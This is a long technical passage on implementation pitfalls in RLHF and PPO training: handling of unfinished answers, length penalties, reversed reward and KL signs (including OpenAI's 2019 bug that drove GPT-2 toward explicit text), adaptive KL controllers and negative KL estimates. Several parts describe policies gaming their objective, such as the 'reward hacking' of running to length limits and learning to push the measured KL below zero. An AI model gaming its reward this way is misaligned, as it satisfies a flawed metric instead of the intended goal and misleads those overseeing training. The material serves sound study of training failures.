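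The 2023 blog post describes both steps under the heading "Rejection sampling", which could mislead someone porting the code, because in PPO the failed answer stays in the batch. The code cuts the text, runs the reward model on it, and then overwrites the score if the period is missing. A port that discarded failed answers and sampled again would remove the penalty for failing.

Huang and colleagues use what they call the "EOS trick", which gives a score of −1 to any answer without EOS. They adopted it after noticing that summaries from OpenAI's released 2020 model always ended in EOS and had fewer than 48 tokens. They only suspect that OpenAI used −1 in 2020, based on the 2019 code. They write in their blog post that the 2020 code stops sampling at EOS, but in their paper that it samples all 48 tokens and replaces whatever follows EOS with padding. The resulting text is the same either way,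 as long as the code also masks everything after the first EOS.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. It avoids scores that the reward model was never trained to give, and it discourages long answers. The second reason assumes that −1 is lower than the score a finished answer would get. The paper prints enough scores to check this. The table shows its scores for one Reddit post, by a man in a five-year relationship who has feelings for a friend, all from the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model.

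| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, finished | −3.42 | −3.63 | −3.23 |
| PPO policy, finished | 2.87 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Base model, unfinished | −6.72 | −6.36 | −4.99 |

On this post, each SFT model would gain between 2.2 and 2.6 points by not finishing. The human-written summary scores −1.66, so an unfinished answer would beat that too under the rule. Across four posts, five of eleven SFT summaries score below −1, and the eleven average −1.09. PPO starts from the SFT model, so on these posts a policy at the start of training gets about the same reward for running to the length limit as for finishing. The raw scores of the unfinished base-model texts were much lower than −1, so here the rule also reduces the penalty that the reward model would have given by accident.

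The final policies finished their summaries anyway, and the formula for the optimal policy shows why. The rule replaces r(x,y) with −1 for every unfinished answer. Let q be the probability that the reference model finishes, and let S be β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over its finished answers. Then, at the optimum,

odds of finishing = q/(1 − q) × exp( (S + 1)/β ).

S is the reward for finished answers at the optimum, after subtracting the KL penalty, so it can be far above the SFT model's average score. PPO found summaries that scored about 3 on this post. Even with a KL penalty of 1, the exponent would be about 60 at β = 0.05, and the optimal policy would practically always finish. The wrong incentive therefore matters mostly early in training, before the policy has found better summaries, and on prompts where every answer scores badly. For example, if the best available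 value of S were −1.66, the exponent would be −13 and the optimal policy would almost never finish.

### The constant depends on where zero lies

Adding the same amount to every score normally leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But if unfinished answers have a fixed score, the addition raises only the scores of finished answers, which changes the optimal policy. At β = 0.05, raising finished scores by one point multiplies the optimal policy's odds of finishing by e²⁰.

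The meaning of −1 therefore depends on how the reward model was normalized. Ziegler and colleagues normalize scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the model that PPO starts from, so −1 is one standard deviation below the average starting answer. If the scores were roughly normal, about one starting answer in six would still score lower. Huang and colleagues instead shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0, as OpenAI did in 2020, without changing the spread. The reward model scores most SFT summaries below the human ones, so −1 is near the SFT average and is a much weaker penalty.

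Without the shift, the effect of the constant −1 depends on where the reward model's scores happen to be centered. Over the validation comparisons in the 2024 paper, the mean score was 2.1 for the 1-billion-parameter reward models, 0.9 for the 2.8-billion ones and 4.8 for the 6.9-billion ones. For the middle size, the standard deviation of the mean across four random seeds was 2.4, so an uncentered −1 could be a harsh penalty in one run and a bonus in another. Logging the share of finished answers that score below the constant can reveal this problem.

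### Four ways to treat the length limit

An answer without EOS has usually run into the length limit. Let p be the probability that the policy finishes within the limit, and r̄ the average score of its finished answers. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the treatment of cut-off answers determines what the policy maximizes on a prompt:

| Treatment | Effective objective |
|---|---|
| Score the fragment | p r̄ + (1 − p) × average raw score of fragments |
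| Give a fixed score c | p r̄ + (1 − p) c |
| Drop the answer from the loss | r̄ alone, to a first approximation |
| Bootstrap from the value model | p r̄ + (1 − p) × average predicted value at the cut |

Scoring the fragment relies on outputs that the reward model was not trained to produce (see the previous section). Giving every cut-off answer a fixed score lets the policy improve its reward by finishing more often as well as by writing better answers. Dropping cut-off answers removes the incentive to finish, so the policy is not penalized for running past the limit on prompts that are hard for it.

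Bootstrapping comes from robotics and games, where simulators often stop an episode after a set number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats such a stop as an interruption instead of an ending, and uses the value model's prediction to estimate the remaining reward. In PPO this means keeping V(next position) at the cut instead of setting it to zero. If the value model predicted 1.5 before "light" in the cut-off weather answer and 1.3 after it, "light" would get a δ of about −0.2, with no penalty for the cut itself. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from this change on simulated walking tasks.

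The method suits RLHF less well. A walking robot receives reward at every step and can reach much the same state early in one episode and late in another, so the value model can learn what usually follows. In RLHF, almost all the reward comes at the end of the answer. If every answer stops by token 53, the training data never show what follows a 53-token fragment, so the value model's prediction there is an extrapolation. The method also changes the objective to the score of an answer with no length limit, which is the wrong goal if the limit will apply in use.

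*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) runs episodes longer before cutting them off, until the missing reward must be small, which reduces the bias from the cutoff. Its bound on the missing reward requires γ < 1, so it offers no guarantee in RLHF, where γ = 1. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) instead pauses long answers at a window length and continues them in the next iteration, so they can reach their real endings. The policy trains on unfinished answers too, but the value model trains only on finished ones, whose final reward is known. The method can also leave out the newest tokens of an unfinished answer, because their advantages are the noisiest.

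### What dropping cut-off answers does

Most of the tests involve training on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks the result and answers can be thousands of tokens long. They mostly use GRPO without a KL penalty, so they show the effect of the length rule more clearly than an RLHF run would. They can't show how a learned reward model would score cut-off answers.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) derives the objective for c = 0. If correct answers score 1 and all others, including cut-off ones, score 0, the policy maximizes p times the accuracy of its finished answers. An 8K-token limit cut off about 40% of answers at first. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because the policy finished more often, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply.

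The Skywork team then compared three versions. The expected updates below leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and assume large groups. ∇ stands for the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest.

| Version | Expected update for a prompt | Weight on ∇p when p = 0.6 and r̄ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cut-off answers at 0 | p∇r̄ + r̄∇p | 0.5 |
| Drop them from the loss but count their zeros in the group mean | p∇r̄ + r̄(1 − p)∇p | 0.2 |
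| Drop them from the loss and the group mean | p∇r̄ | 0 |

In the experiment, when cut-off answers counted in neither the loss nor the mean, accuracy among finished answers kept rising, but a growing share of answers hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. The team called this a form of reward hacking. Counting the zero scores of cut-off answers only in the mean gave results in between. When the team tested the models with a 32K limit, which rarely cuts an answer off, all three versions had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest. The team therefore kept the zero score. In its 7B mathematics model, the first stage of training shortened answers from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy.

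ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, had reached the opposite conclusion two months earlier. It argues that punishing a cut-off answer adds noise, because the reasoning may have been sound. Dropping such answers from the loss, which it calls overlong filtering, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. The complete method reached 50%. The changes were added cumulatively, so the six-point gain is the effect of adding filtering to plain GRPO, not its effect within the complete method.

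The length limit explains part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared filtering with a negative reward at four limits. Filtering clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of answers were initially too long. The gain was smaller at 16K and nearly gone at 24K. At 32K, filtering did worse, scoring 70.2% against 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 45.1% against 48.0% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. The AIME gap could be noise, since the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a single result. The programming gap is larger, and it remained when the models could write up to 64K tokens.

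*Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques on Qwen3 models, also found that filtering helped substantially with an 8K-token limit but little with a 20K one. Many of the answers cut off at 20K were repeating themselves or failing to stop, so penalizing them was appropriate. At 8K, more of the cut-off answers were reasonable and needed more tokens to finish. These results support filtering when the limit is tight and a penalty when it is generous, but they don't explain why Skywork saw no gain at 8K.

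Filtering usually lengthens answers, as expected from the missing ∇p term. *VL Norm* (2025) tried it on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3B model and got the longest answers of any variant, but not better results. In *Part I*, filtering lengthened answers at 20K but shortened them at 8K. It also reduced the share of cut-off answers that were stuck in repetition. A possible reason is that penalizing a cut-off answer lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the good ones, and makes the policy worse at stopping at the right point.

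Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tested a rule that filters out only some cut-off answers to programming problems. It drops a cut-off answer, with a set probability, only if the answer isn't marked wrong and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before. Repetitive answers therefore keep their penalty. When every cut-off answer was filtered out, performance rose quickly and then declined. The rule was more stable than filtering all or none of them and gave higher final performance, but dropping just 30% of the eligible answers made outputs grow about as fast as dropping all cut-off answers.

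### Penalizing length before the limit

DAPO also has a gradual length penalty. It is 0 up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, where generation stops. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, with a penalty of −0.5, earns 0.5 in total. This explicitly changes the objective from accuracy alone to accuracy minus a penalty for length. Adding the penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%. In the *VL Norm* test, it produced the shortest answers and didn't help, perhaps because it left too little room to explore.

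Copying the formula can introduce an error because sources define L_cache differently. In DAPO, L_cache is the width of the penalty zone, 4,096 tokens, and the penalty starts at L_max − L_cache. In a similar formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), L_cache is the length at which the penalty starts. Putting DAPO's 4,096 into that version starts the penalty 12,288 tokens too early. An answer of 12,288 tokens would receive half the maximum penalty, whereas DAPO would give it none. The program would run normally, but the policy would learn to write short answers.

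A hard cutoff can also be a legitimate objective. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to answers that are correct and within a length threshold, and 0 to all others, to encourage short answers. The same formula is an error in a run described as maximizing accuracy alone. A hard cutoff also doesn't reliably shorten answers. When *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) forced truncation on problems the model had already mastered, gradients exploded, and answers became longer on average and filled with meaningless repetition.

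Raising the limit avoids much of the problem but takes more computation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) chose a limit of 16K so that fewer than 10% of answers would exceed it at the start of training. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of answers exceeded the limit, and the paper acknowledges that this may select against long answers. Such selection can also distort an experiment's conclusions. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning removed a marker that fine-tuning had planted in a model's reasoning. But about half of the model's answers had hit a limit of 3,072 tokens, so the training might have been punishing long answers that happened to contain the marker. A rerun at 8,192 tokens still cut off 23% of answers at the start of training, so the researchers counted the marker only in finished answers. Its rate there fell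 to 0.03% of the original, which ruled out length as the whole explanation.

### Cutting the prompt

Prompts also have a length limit, and the objective is an average over prompts, so cutting them changes which prompts it averages over. Ziegler and colleagues cut news articles at the last newline to keep sentences whole. OpenAI's 2020 code, as Huang and colleagues describe it, removes the last paragraph of a Reddit post if the formatted prompt exceeds 512 tokens, which shortens one example from 519 tokens to 449.

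Keeping the first 512 tokens would save more of that post but lose the last seven tokens of the prompt, including the "TL;DR:" that asks for a summary, so the policy might continue the broken sentence instead. Cutting seven tokens from the left would keep the request and lose only part of the line that names the subreddit, though a post further over the limit would lose its title too. Removing a paragraph deletes the end of the story in this example, which a human-written summary might well mention. Whichever rule a program uses, the reward model should receive prompts cut in the same way during its training and during PPO. Otherwise it may score a summary against a post that the policy received only in part.

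## Wrong signs on the reward and the KL penalty

A correct reward array adds the score and subtracts β times each token's log-ratio. A one-character error can reverse either sign, and the policy then trains towards an unintended goal. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, in the project that introduced the objective R(x,y).

### The 2019 bug

Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write positive, happy continuations of passages from books. While reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model learned to write negative continuations, still in natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run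 and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives nearly the same account. Neither text includes the faulty line of code, a sample of the output or a training curve.

Both texts suggest a remedy modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the assembly line, so that any labeler could have stopped the training. This implies that labelers saw the model's output during the run. If they did, their feedback may have made that output worse. When the team collected labels during training, it regularly retrained the reward model on them. In some comparisons, labelers chose among two continuations from the current policy and two from the original model. Each time a labeler chose an ordinary continuation over an explicit one, the next reward model would learn to give explicit text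 a lower score, which the reversed sign would turn into a higher reward.

### Four combinations of signs

To see what each combination of signs does, suppose the weather prompt has only three possible answers and β = 0.1. "Sunny and warm" has a score of 2.0 and a log-probability of −4.4 under the reference model, as before. A fluent insult has a score of −2.0 and a log-probability of −9. A string of unrelated words has a score of −1.0 and a log-probability of −40, or about −10 per token.

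| Objective | "Sunny and warm" | Insult | Unrelated words | Optimal policy writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score − β × KL (correct) | 1.56 | −2.90 | −5.00 | "Sunny and warm" |
| −score − β × KL | −2.44 | 1.10 | −3.00 | the insult |
| score + β × KL | 2.44 | −1.10 | 3.00 | unrelated words |
| −score + β × KL | −1.56 | 2.90 | 5.00 | unrelated words |

When the objective subtracts the KL term, the numbers are the score, with its sign in that row, plus β log ρ. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(number/β). With the reward reversed, this is

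π ∝ ρ exp(−r/β).

The factor ρ still keeps the policy close to ordinary language, but the exponential now favors the lowest scores. In the example, the insult is e³⁵ times as likely as "Sunny and warm". The KL penalty, which normally protects the quality of the text, now keeps these low-scoring outputs coherent. A more accurate reward model would make the failure worse, because its lowest scores would better match what people dislike.

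When the objective adds the KL term instead of subtracting it, the usual formula ρ exp(r/β) no longer gives the optimum. Substituting −β for β gives ρ exp(−r/β), which minimizes score + β × KL. KL is convex in the policy, so mixing two policies never gives more KL than the weighted average of theirs. The maximum is therefore a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt, the one with the highest score − β log ρ. The table shows this quantity, with the score's sign reversed in the last row.

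The bonus for unlikely text can be much larger than any score. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a string of 24 tokens picked at random has an average log-probability of −260 or lower under any reference model with that vocabulary. At β = 0.1, a policy that always wrote such a string would typically receive a bonus of at least 26 points, while Ziegler and colleagues scaled their scores to a standard deviation of 1. Training starts at the reference model, where all log-ratios are zero, and the bonus then reinforces whichever tokens the policy has already made more likely, so PPO would probably not find the most unlikely string. The text could end up as repetition of a few arbitrary words.

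Leaving out the KL term can also produce gibberish, so gibberish doesn't prove that the KL sign is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on a known sentiment reward without a KL penalty, and its samples contain strings such as "easily easily easily!"

The last row, −score + β × KL, is the correct objective with its overall sign reversed. A missing minus sign in the policy loss can produce this error. Optimizers minimize, so the code has to multiply PPO's objective by −1. Without that factor, clipping also stops limiting the updates. In the weather example, "Sunny" has a positive advantage, so the faulty update lowers its probability. Once the probability ratio falls below 0.8, the minimum in PPO's formula selects the unclipped term, and the gradient keeps pushing the probability down. If the sign error is in the reward array instead, the advantages change sign, and clipping limits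 the updates as usual.

This objective also passes the check that the expected update is zero at π*, because −R, like R, is the same for every answer there. But π* is now the minimum, so training moves the policy away from it after any small deviation.

### Which signs OpenAI's bug reversed

A literal reading of the bug description, with both the reward and the KL penalty reversed, gives the objective −score + β × KL, which should produce gibberish. But Ziegler and colleagues write that the model was "still regularizing towards natural language", so the KL term must have ended up with its correct sign, making the effective objective −score − β × KL. This is an inference from their description, since the code with the bug isn't public.

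The description makes sense if "reward" means the whole of R, including the penalty. Reversing R alone gives −score + β × KL, which fits the remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. If the same bug also reversed the penalty inside R, the KL term changed sign twice:

−(score + β × KL) = −score − β × KL.

The KL penalty would have easily allowed the behavior that followed. Suppose a policy writes only text of a certain kind but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within that kind. Its KL from the reference model is −log p, where p is the probability that the reference model writes such text. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in their sentiment runs to reach a KL of 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), which corresponds to p = e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the faulty run had the same target, the model could have switched entirely to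 explicit text even if GPT-2 produced it only once in 22,000 continuations.

The paper calls the output "maximally bad", which is accurate only in a narrow sense. Training pushed the policy toward the lowest scores from one reward model while keeping it near GPT-2. It could not target kinds of bad output that the reward model didn't score as bad.

In online discussions of AI risk, some commentators saw the incident as evidence that a trivial bug could make a powerful AI system pursue the opposite of what people value. They argued that the probability of such a bug can't be negligible if one has already occurred at a major AI company. Others replied that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would misbehave visibly while it was still weak, so people would switch it off. They added that a reversed sign is a well-known error that developers already look for, and that it does the most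 harm only when everything else works.

The sign analysis supports part of the worry, since a good reward model and a working KL penalty did make the result worse than gibberish. The incident is weaker evidence on whether people would catch such a bug in time. A single sample would have revealed the problem, as the skeptics would expect, but nobody who could stop the run was looking. One run also can't show how common these bugs are. The model didn't hide its behavior, so the incident provides little evidence about a system that could hide it.

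### How the sign slips in documentation

The sign error in the 2023 blog post by Huang and colleagues is in its worked example, which defines `non_score_reward` as β times the log-ratio and adds it to the score. This rewards drift from the reference policy. The table uses the post's log-ratios and score of 0.4, with β set to 0.15, the starting value in the post's style runs.

| | comma | he | would | Sum |
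|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | −0.332 | −0.043 | 0.635 | 0.261 |
| Reward as printed | −0.050 | −0.006 | 0.495 | 0.439 |
| Reward under the stated objective | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 | 0.361 |

The difference is small at this stage. All log-ratios are zero on the first batch, so comparing a new implementation with a correct one on that batch would not reveal the error.

A 2024 version of the post by Huang and colleagues keeps the plus sign and adds another error by giving one token a log-probability of positive 3.3213, which would mean a probability of about 28.

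OpenAI's released code appears to subtract the penalty, as the paper does. The 2024 version shows three samples from a summarization run with their scores, KL and total rewards. One has a score of 2.09, a KL of 19.45 and a total of 1.50. Subtracting 0.03 × 19.45 from the score gives 1.51, while adding it gives 2.67. The other two samples also fit subtraction with β = 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for this task. The samples almost certainly come from OpenAI's original code, because the 2023 post links them to a project named after OpenAI's repository and says the run used the only type of cloud machine on which that code works. If so, the code subtracts the penalty, unless it logs a different total from the one it trains on.

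Part of the confusion comes from the name non_score_reward. A program can store a positive penalty and subtract it, or store a negative number and add it. Hugging Face's PPO documentation describes non_score_reward as "basically" β times the KL and defines the total as the score minus this quantity. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a report on an early version of the TRL library, defines it the same way and also subtracts it. The blog post defines it as positive but adds it. Moving the minus sign between the definition and the total means changing both lines, so the sign is easy to lose when reorganizing code.

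### A controller that adjusts β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β after each batch:

e = clip( (KL(π, ρ) − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

β rises when the KL is above the target, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and falls when the KL is below the target, which lets the policy move further away. The table shows one update from β = 0.15 with a target of 6 nats, the settings Huang and colleagues list for the style tasks.

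| Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1530 |
| 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1515 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.1470 |
| −3 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.1470 |

Because of the clipping, β changes by at most 2% per batch, and at that rate it takes about 35 batches to double or halve. A full run of 2 million answers in batches of 1,024 has about 1,950 batches, so β can change by many orders of magnitude.

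With this controller, the policy is effectively trained to get the highest average score at a given KL. Doubling every score no longer changes the final policy, because the controller ends up doubling β as well. But the controller measures only the KL, so it doesn't correct a reversed reward. It would keep a policy that seeks the worst answers at the target KL as steadily as a correct one. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course that practitioners watch the KL during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. In a run like OpenAI's, the KL could look normal even with the reward reversed.

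The code replaces the formula's factor of 0.1 with n_steps divided by a horizon of 10,000. If n_steps is the number of answers in a batch, 1,024, the factor is 0.102, which matches the paper. Counting tokens instead, at 24 per answer, would raise the factor to about 2.5, and β could change by almost half in a single update. If n_steps were 1 for each batch, β could change by only about 4% over the whole run, which would make the controller nearly useless.

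Lambert reports that Hugging Face removed the controller when it rewrote TRL, and that most people now use a small fixed β or, in many runs with program-checked answers, no KL term. The same controller is still an option in verl.

### When the controller makes a sign error worse

The measured KL can be negative when the code evaluates answers with different probabilities from those used to sample them. The controller treats this like a KL far below the target and lowers β by 2% each batch. The update in verl's version doesn't treat a negative value as an error either. If the measurement stays negative, β falls from 0.15 to 0.02 in 100 batches. It never reaches zero or changes sign, but the KL term soon has almost no effect. The true KL could be far above the target by then, so the controller would be weakening the penalty when it should be strengthening it.

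A reversed KL sign can raise or lower β, depending on where the mistake is. Suppose the code computes log(ρ/π) instead of log(π/ρ) and uses it for both the reward and the controller. The policy gets a bonus for drifting from ρ, but the measured KL is negative on average, so β falls and the bonus shrinks. The run ends up maximizing the score with almost no KL term.

Suppose the code measures the KL correctly but adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, as in the blog post's example. Once the KL passes the target, the controller raises β to pull the policy back. The larger β increases the bonus for drifting, so the KL rises further and β rises again. After 100 batches above the target, β is 7 times as large, and after 200 it is more than 50 times as large.

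Reversing the controller's own error term, so that it computes target minus KL, makes the controller push the KL away from the target. The KL starts at zero, so β initially rises by 2% per batch. If the KL stays below the target, β reaches 1.1 after 100 batches and 57 after 300, and the policy can hardly move from the reference model. If the KL passes the target before β has grown enough, β begins to fall and the policy drifts further. The same bug can therefore produce a run that learns almost nothing or one with almost no KL penalty, depending on the learning rate and the random seed.

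The controller also has to measure the KL from the right model, which for Ziegler and colleagues is the reference model, ρ. PyTorch describes its version the same way, with a higher β pulling the model back towards the reference model. The 2023 blog post instead describes β as depending on the KL between the current policy and "the previous policy". This wording may come from the original PPO algorithm. As Lambert notes, one variant of that algorithm doubled or halved its own β to keep the KL near a target, and that KL was between successive policies.

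These two KL values differ greatly in size, and Hugging Face's documentation warns against confusing them. In the blog post's comparison of optimizers, the approximate KL between the policy before and after two epochs of updates was 0.0004 with OpenAI's code. Even if that figure is per token, it comes to only about 0.01 for a 24-token answer. With a target of 6 nats, a controller that used this value would lower β by 2% after every batch. After about 340 batches, β would be a thousandth of its starting value, and the policy would train with almost no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

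## KL penalties computed from probabilities the sampler did not use

A KL divergence can't be negative, but PPO training logs sometimes show negative values for it. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user quotes a TRL warning that the KL had reached −5529.82, possibly because of wrong generation settings. The user had tried several remedies without success, including setting a minimum output length, which can itself make the measured KL negative.

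### Noise or a bug

The logged KL is the average of log(π/ρ) over sampled answers. Single log-ratios can be negative in a correct run, as the one for "and" is in the weather example. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the sampled average is unbiased but noisy, and can also be negative by chance.

Chance can explain only small negative values. If the answers come from π, the average of ρ/π is at most 1, so an answer has a log-ratio below −c with probability at most e⁻ᶜ. A value of −10 or lower should occur at most once in 22,000 answers. For n independent answers, the same argument applied to the product of the ratios shows that the average log-ratio falls below −c with probability at most e⁻ⁿᶜ. In a batch of 1,024 answers, even an average of −0.01 or lower should occur at most once in 28,000 batches. A clearly negative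 batch average therefore means the answers didn't come from the distribution whose probabilities the code used.

### Why the average becomes negative

Let q be the distribution that the sampler really draws from. If the code takes its log-probabilities from π, the average it measures is

Σ q log(π/ρ) = Σ q log(q/ρ) − Σ q log(q/π) = KL(q‖ρ) − KL(q‖π).

Both terms on the right are at least zero, but their difference is negative whenever q is closer to ρ than to π. Take a one-token answer with two possible tokens:

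| | Token A | Token B | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| π | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.193 if π samples |
| q | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.085 if q samples |
| log(π/ρ) | 0.470 | −0.916 | |

The true KL(π‖ρ) is 0.193, but the code measures 0.020 − 0.105 = −0.085. Since the code subtracts β times this negative number, the penalty raises the average reward. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that a policy can learn to push the measured KL below zero, which can be much easier than earning a better score.

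A negative average KL penalty doesn't always change what the policy learns. If the sampler can produce every token and the value model is exact, π still converges to the optimal policy π*. All answers have the same R at π*, so the expected update there is zero whichever answers the sampler picks. However, the measured KL is wrong, and the generated text follows q instead of π. The negative penalty does more harm when the sampler excludes some tokens.

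Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that computes the KL exactly at each position by summing over the vocabulary, and uses sampling only for the preceding text. Its variance is never higher than that of the usual average. In the example it would give 0.193 under either sampler. It can't be negative, so it would also remove the negative estimates that reveal a mismatch between the sampler and the log-probabilities.

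### Tokens the sampler never picks

Let m be the total probability that π gives to the tokens the sampler allows. The sampler rescales these tokens by 1/m, and the measured average at that position becomes

KL(q‖ρ) + log m.

The second term is zero or negative. The policy can lower it by moving probability to excluded tokens, without changing the generated text.

A minimum length has this effect because the sampler blocks EOS until the answer is long enough. Suppose that for the first 20 tokens the policy gives EOS a probability of 90%, the reference model gives it almost none, and the two agree on the relative odds of all other tokens. With EOS blocked, the sampled text is what the reference model would write. But each of these tokens has a log-ratio of log 0.1, or −2.3, so the measured KL over all 20 is −46. At β = 0.1 this adds 4.6 to the reward, while scores typically have a standard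 deviation of 1 or 2. Without the minimum length, the same policy would usually stop at the first token.

Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens. If k = 2 and the reference model gives two tokens 45% each, while the policy gives them 30% each and spreads the rest thinly, every sampled token has a log-ratio of −0.41. Over 50 tokens, this adds up to about −20. Unlike top-k, top-p sampling closely limits how negative the measured KL can get, because it keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At p = 0.9, the measured KL can't go below ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 per token.

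PPO doesn't differentiate the reward, so it doesn't directly raise the probability of excluded tokens, but it can still increase the bonus indirectly. It reinforces earlier tokens that lead to contexts where m is small. Also, when the value model overestimates the return, PPO lowers the probability of the tokens it sampled. Some of that probability goes to excluded tokens, which increases the bonus on later samples.

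Hugging Face's FAQ recommends turning off the minimum length, top-k and top-p for PPO. Its recommended settings also use EOS as the padding token, which carries the risks described earlier. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's 2019 code also sampled from the whole vocabulary and kept sampling after an EOS token.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the sampling restriction in its GRPO-style training and corrects the probabilities by recording which tokens the sampler allowed at each position and applying the same mask to the current policy. Combined with top-p sampling, this kept the model's language consistent during training. If the KL term also uses the masked probabilities, its average is KL(q‖ρ), which can't be negative.

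### Temperature, dropout and padding

A sampler with temperature T divides the logits by T before turning them into probabilities. The training code has to do the same for the policy and the reference model, as OpenAI's 2019 code does. In an informal test, Huang and colleagues left out this division, and the KL rose faster than expected while performance got worse.

The formula for the optimal policy may explain this. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0 and 1.8 and β = 0.1, the optimal odds are e² to 1, or about 7 to 1. If the code computes probabilities without dividing the logits by the temperature, training brings those probabilities to these odds. Sampling at T = 0.7, the value in the blog post's sampling example, then sharpens the odds to e²·⁸⁶ to 1, or about 17 to 1. These are the optimal odds for β = 0.07, so the penalty is effectively 30% weaker. Huang and colleagues published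 no curves from this test, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

The error is hard to notice when the sampling temperature is below 1. With π = (0.8, 0.2) and T = 0.7, the code would measure a plausible KL of 0.30. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and can make the measured KL negative. The q in the worked example is this π at a temperature of about 3.4.

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so every pass through the policy uses a slightly different model and the log-probabilities aren't reproducible. Huang and colleagues turn it off because it makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves PPO's ratios away from 1 before any update. Dropout also biases the KL estimate. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model ρ, and samples are generated with dropout off but scored with dropout on, the measured KL averages −KL(ρ‖π with dropout),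 which is negative from the first batch.

Code that doesn't mask padding tokens adds their log-ratios to the KL sum, even though the policy didn't sample them as part of the answer. The resulting error can have either sign. Suppose an answer has 23 tokens in 53 slots, and the policy gives the padding token half as much probability as the reference model does at each of the other 30. The measured KL is then too low by about 21, which raises the reward by about one point at β = 0.05. An answer that fills all its slots has no padding error, so the error favors short answers. If the policy gives padding more probability than the reference model does, the error favors long ones.

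### A wrong or moving reference model

Loading the wrong reference model doesn't by itself make the average log-ratio negative. If the policy samples its own answers, that average is a true KL from whichever model the code loaded. The penalty is valid, but it pulls the policy towards the wrong model. For example, loading the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one makes the optimal policy proportional to ρ_pretrained exp(r/β), which can undo some of the fine-tuning.

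Sometimes the reference model is the same network as the policy, because assigning a model to a second variable in Python doesn't copy its weights. Every log-ratio is then zero for the whole run, so the penalty disappears.

The reference model can also change by accident, for example if the code that copies new policy weights to the sampler also overwrites the reference model. Let ρ be the original reference distribution, r the reward and β the penalty weight. If the policy reaches its optimum before each overwrite, the first optimum is proportional to ρ exp(r/β), the second to ρ exp(2r/β), and the nth to ρ exp(nr/β). After n rounds, the effective penalty weight has therefore fallen to β/n. The logged KL returns to zero after every overwrite, so it never looks large.

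Every log-ratio should be zero in the first batch, so checking that batch can reveal some of these errors. A wrong checkpoint makes the average log-ratio positive, and dropout usually makes it negative. The check does not detect shared weights, a missing temperature or a restricted sampler, because these affect the log-ratios only after the policy has begun to change, if at all.

### Inference engines and training code

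Even when all of these settings are correct, q and π can differ because many systems generate answers with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP. Both engines load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding error.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM and FSDP could give significantly different probabilities for the same token, in extreme cases 1 from one and 0 from the other. They also found that vLLM didn't return the adjusted probabilities it had used for sampling, and patched it to do so. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) traced four collapsed GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter model to differences between engines' token probabilities. The usual fixes had failed, and even runs with one update per batch had collapsed, which pointed to this cause.

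Most of this work uses GRPO or REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, on mathematics problems. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes that GRPO runs now commonly omit the KL term. The experiments therefore mainly measure damage to the policy update and provide little direct evidence about the KL penalty in PPO-based RLHF.

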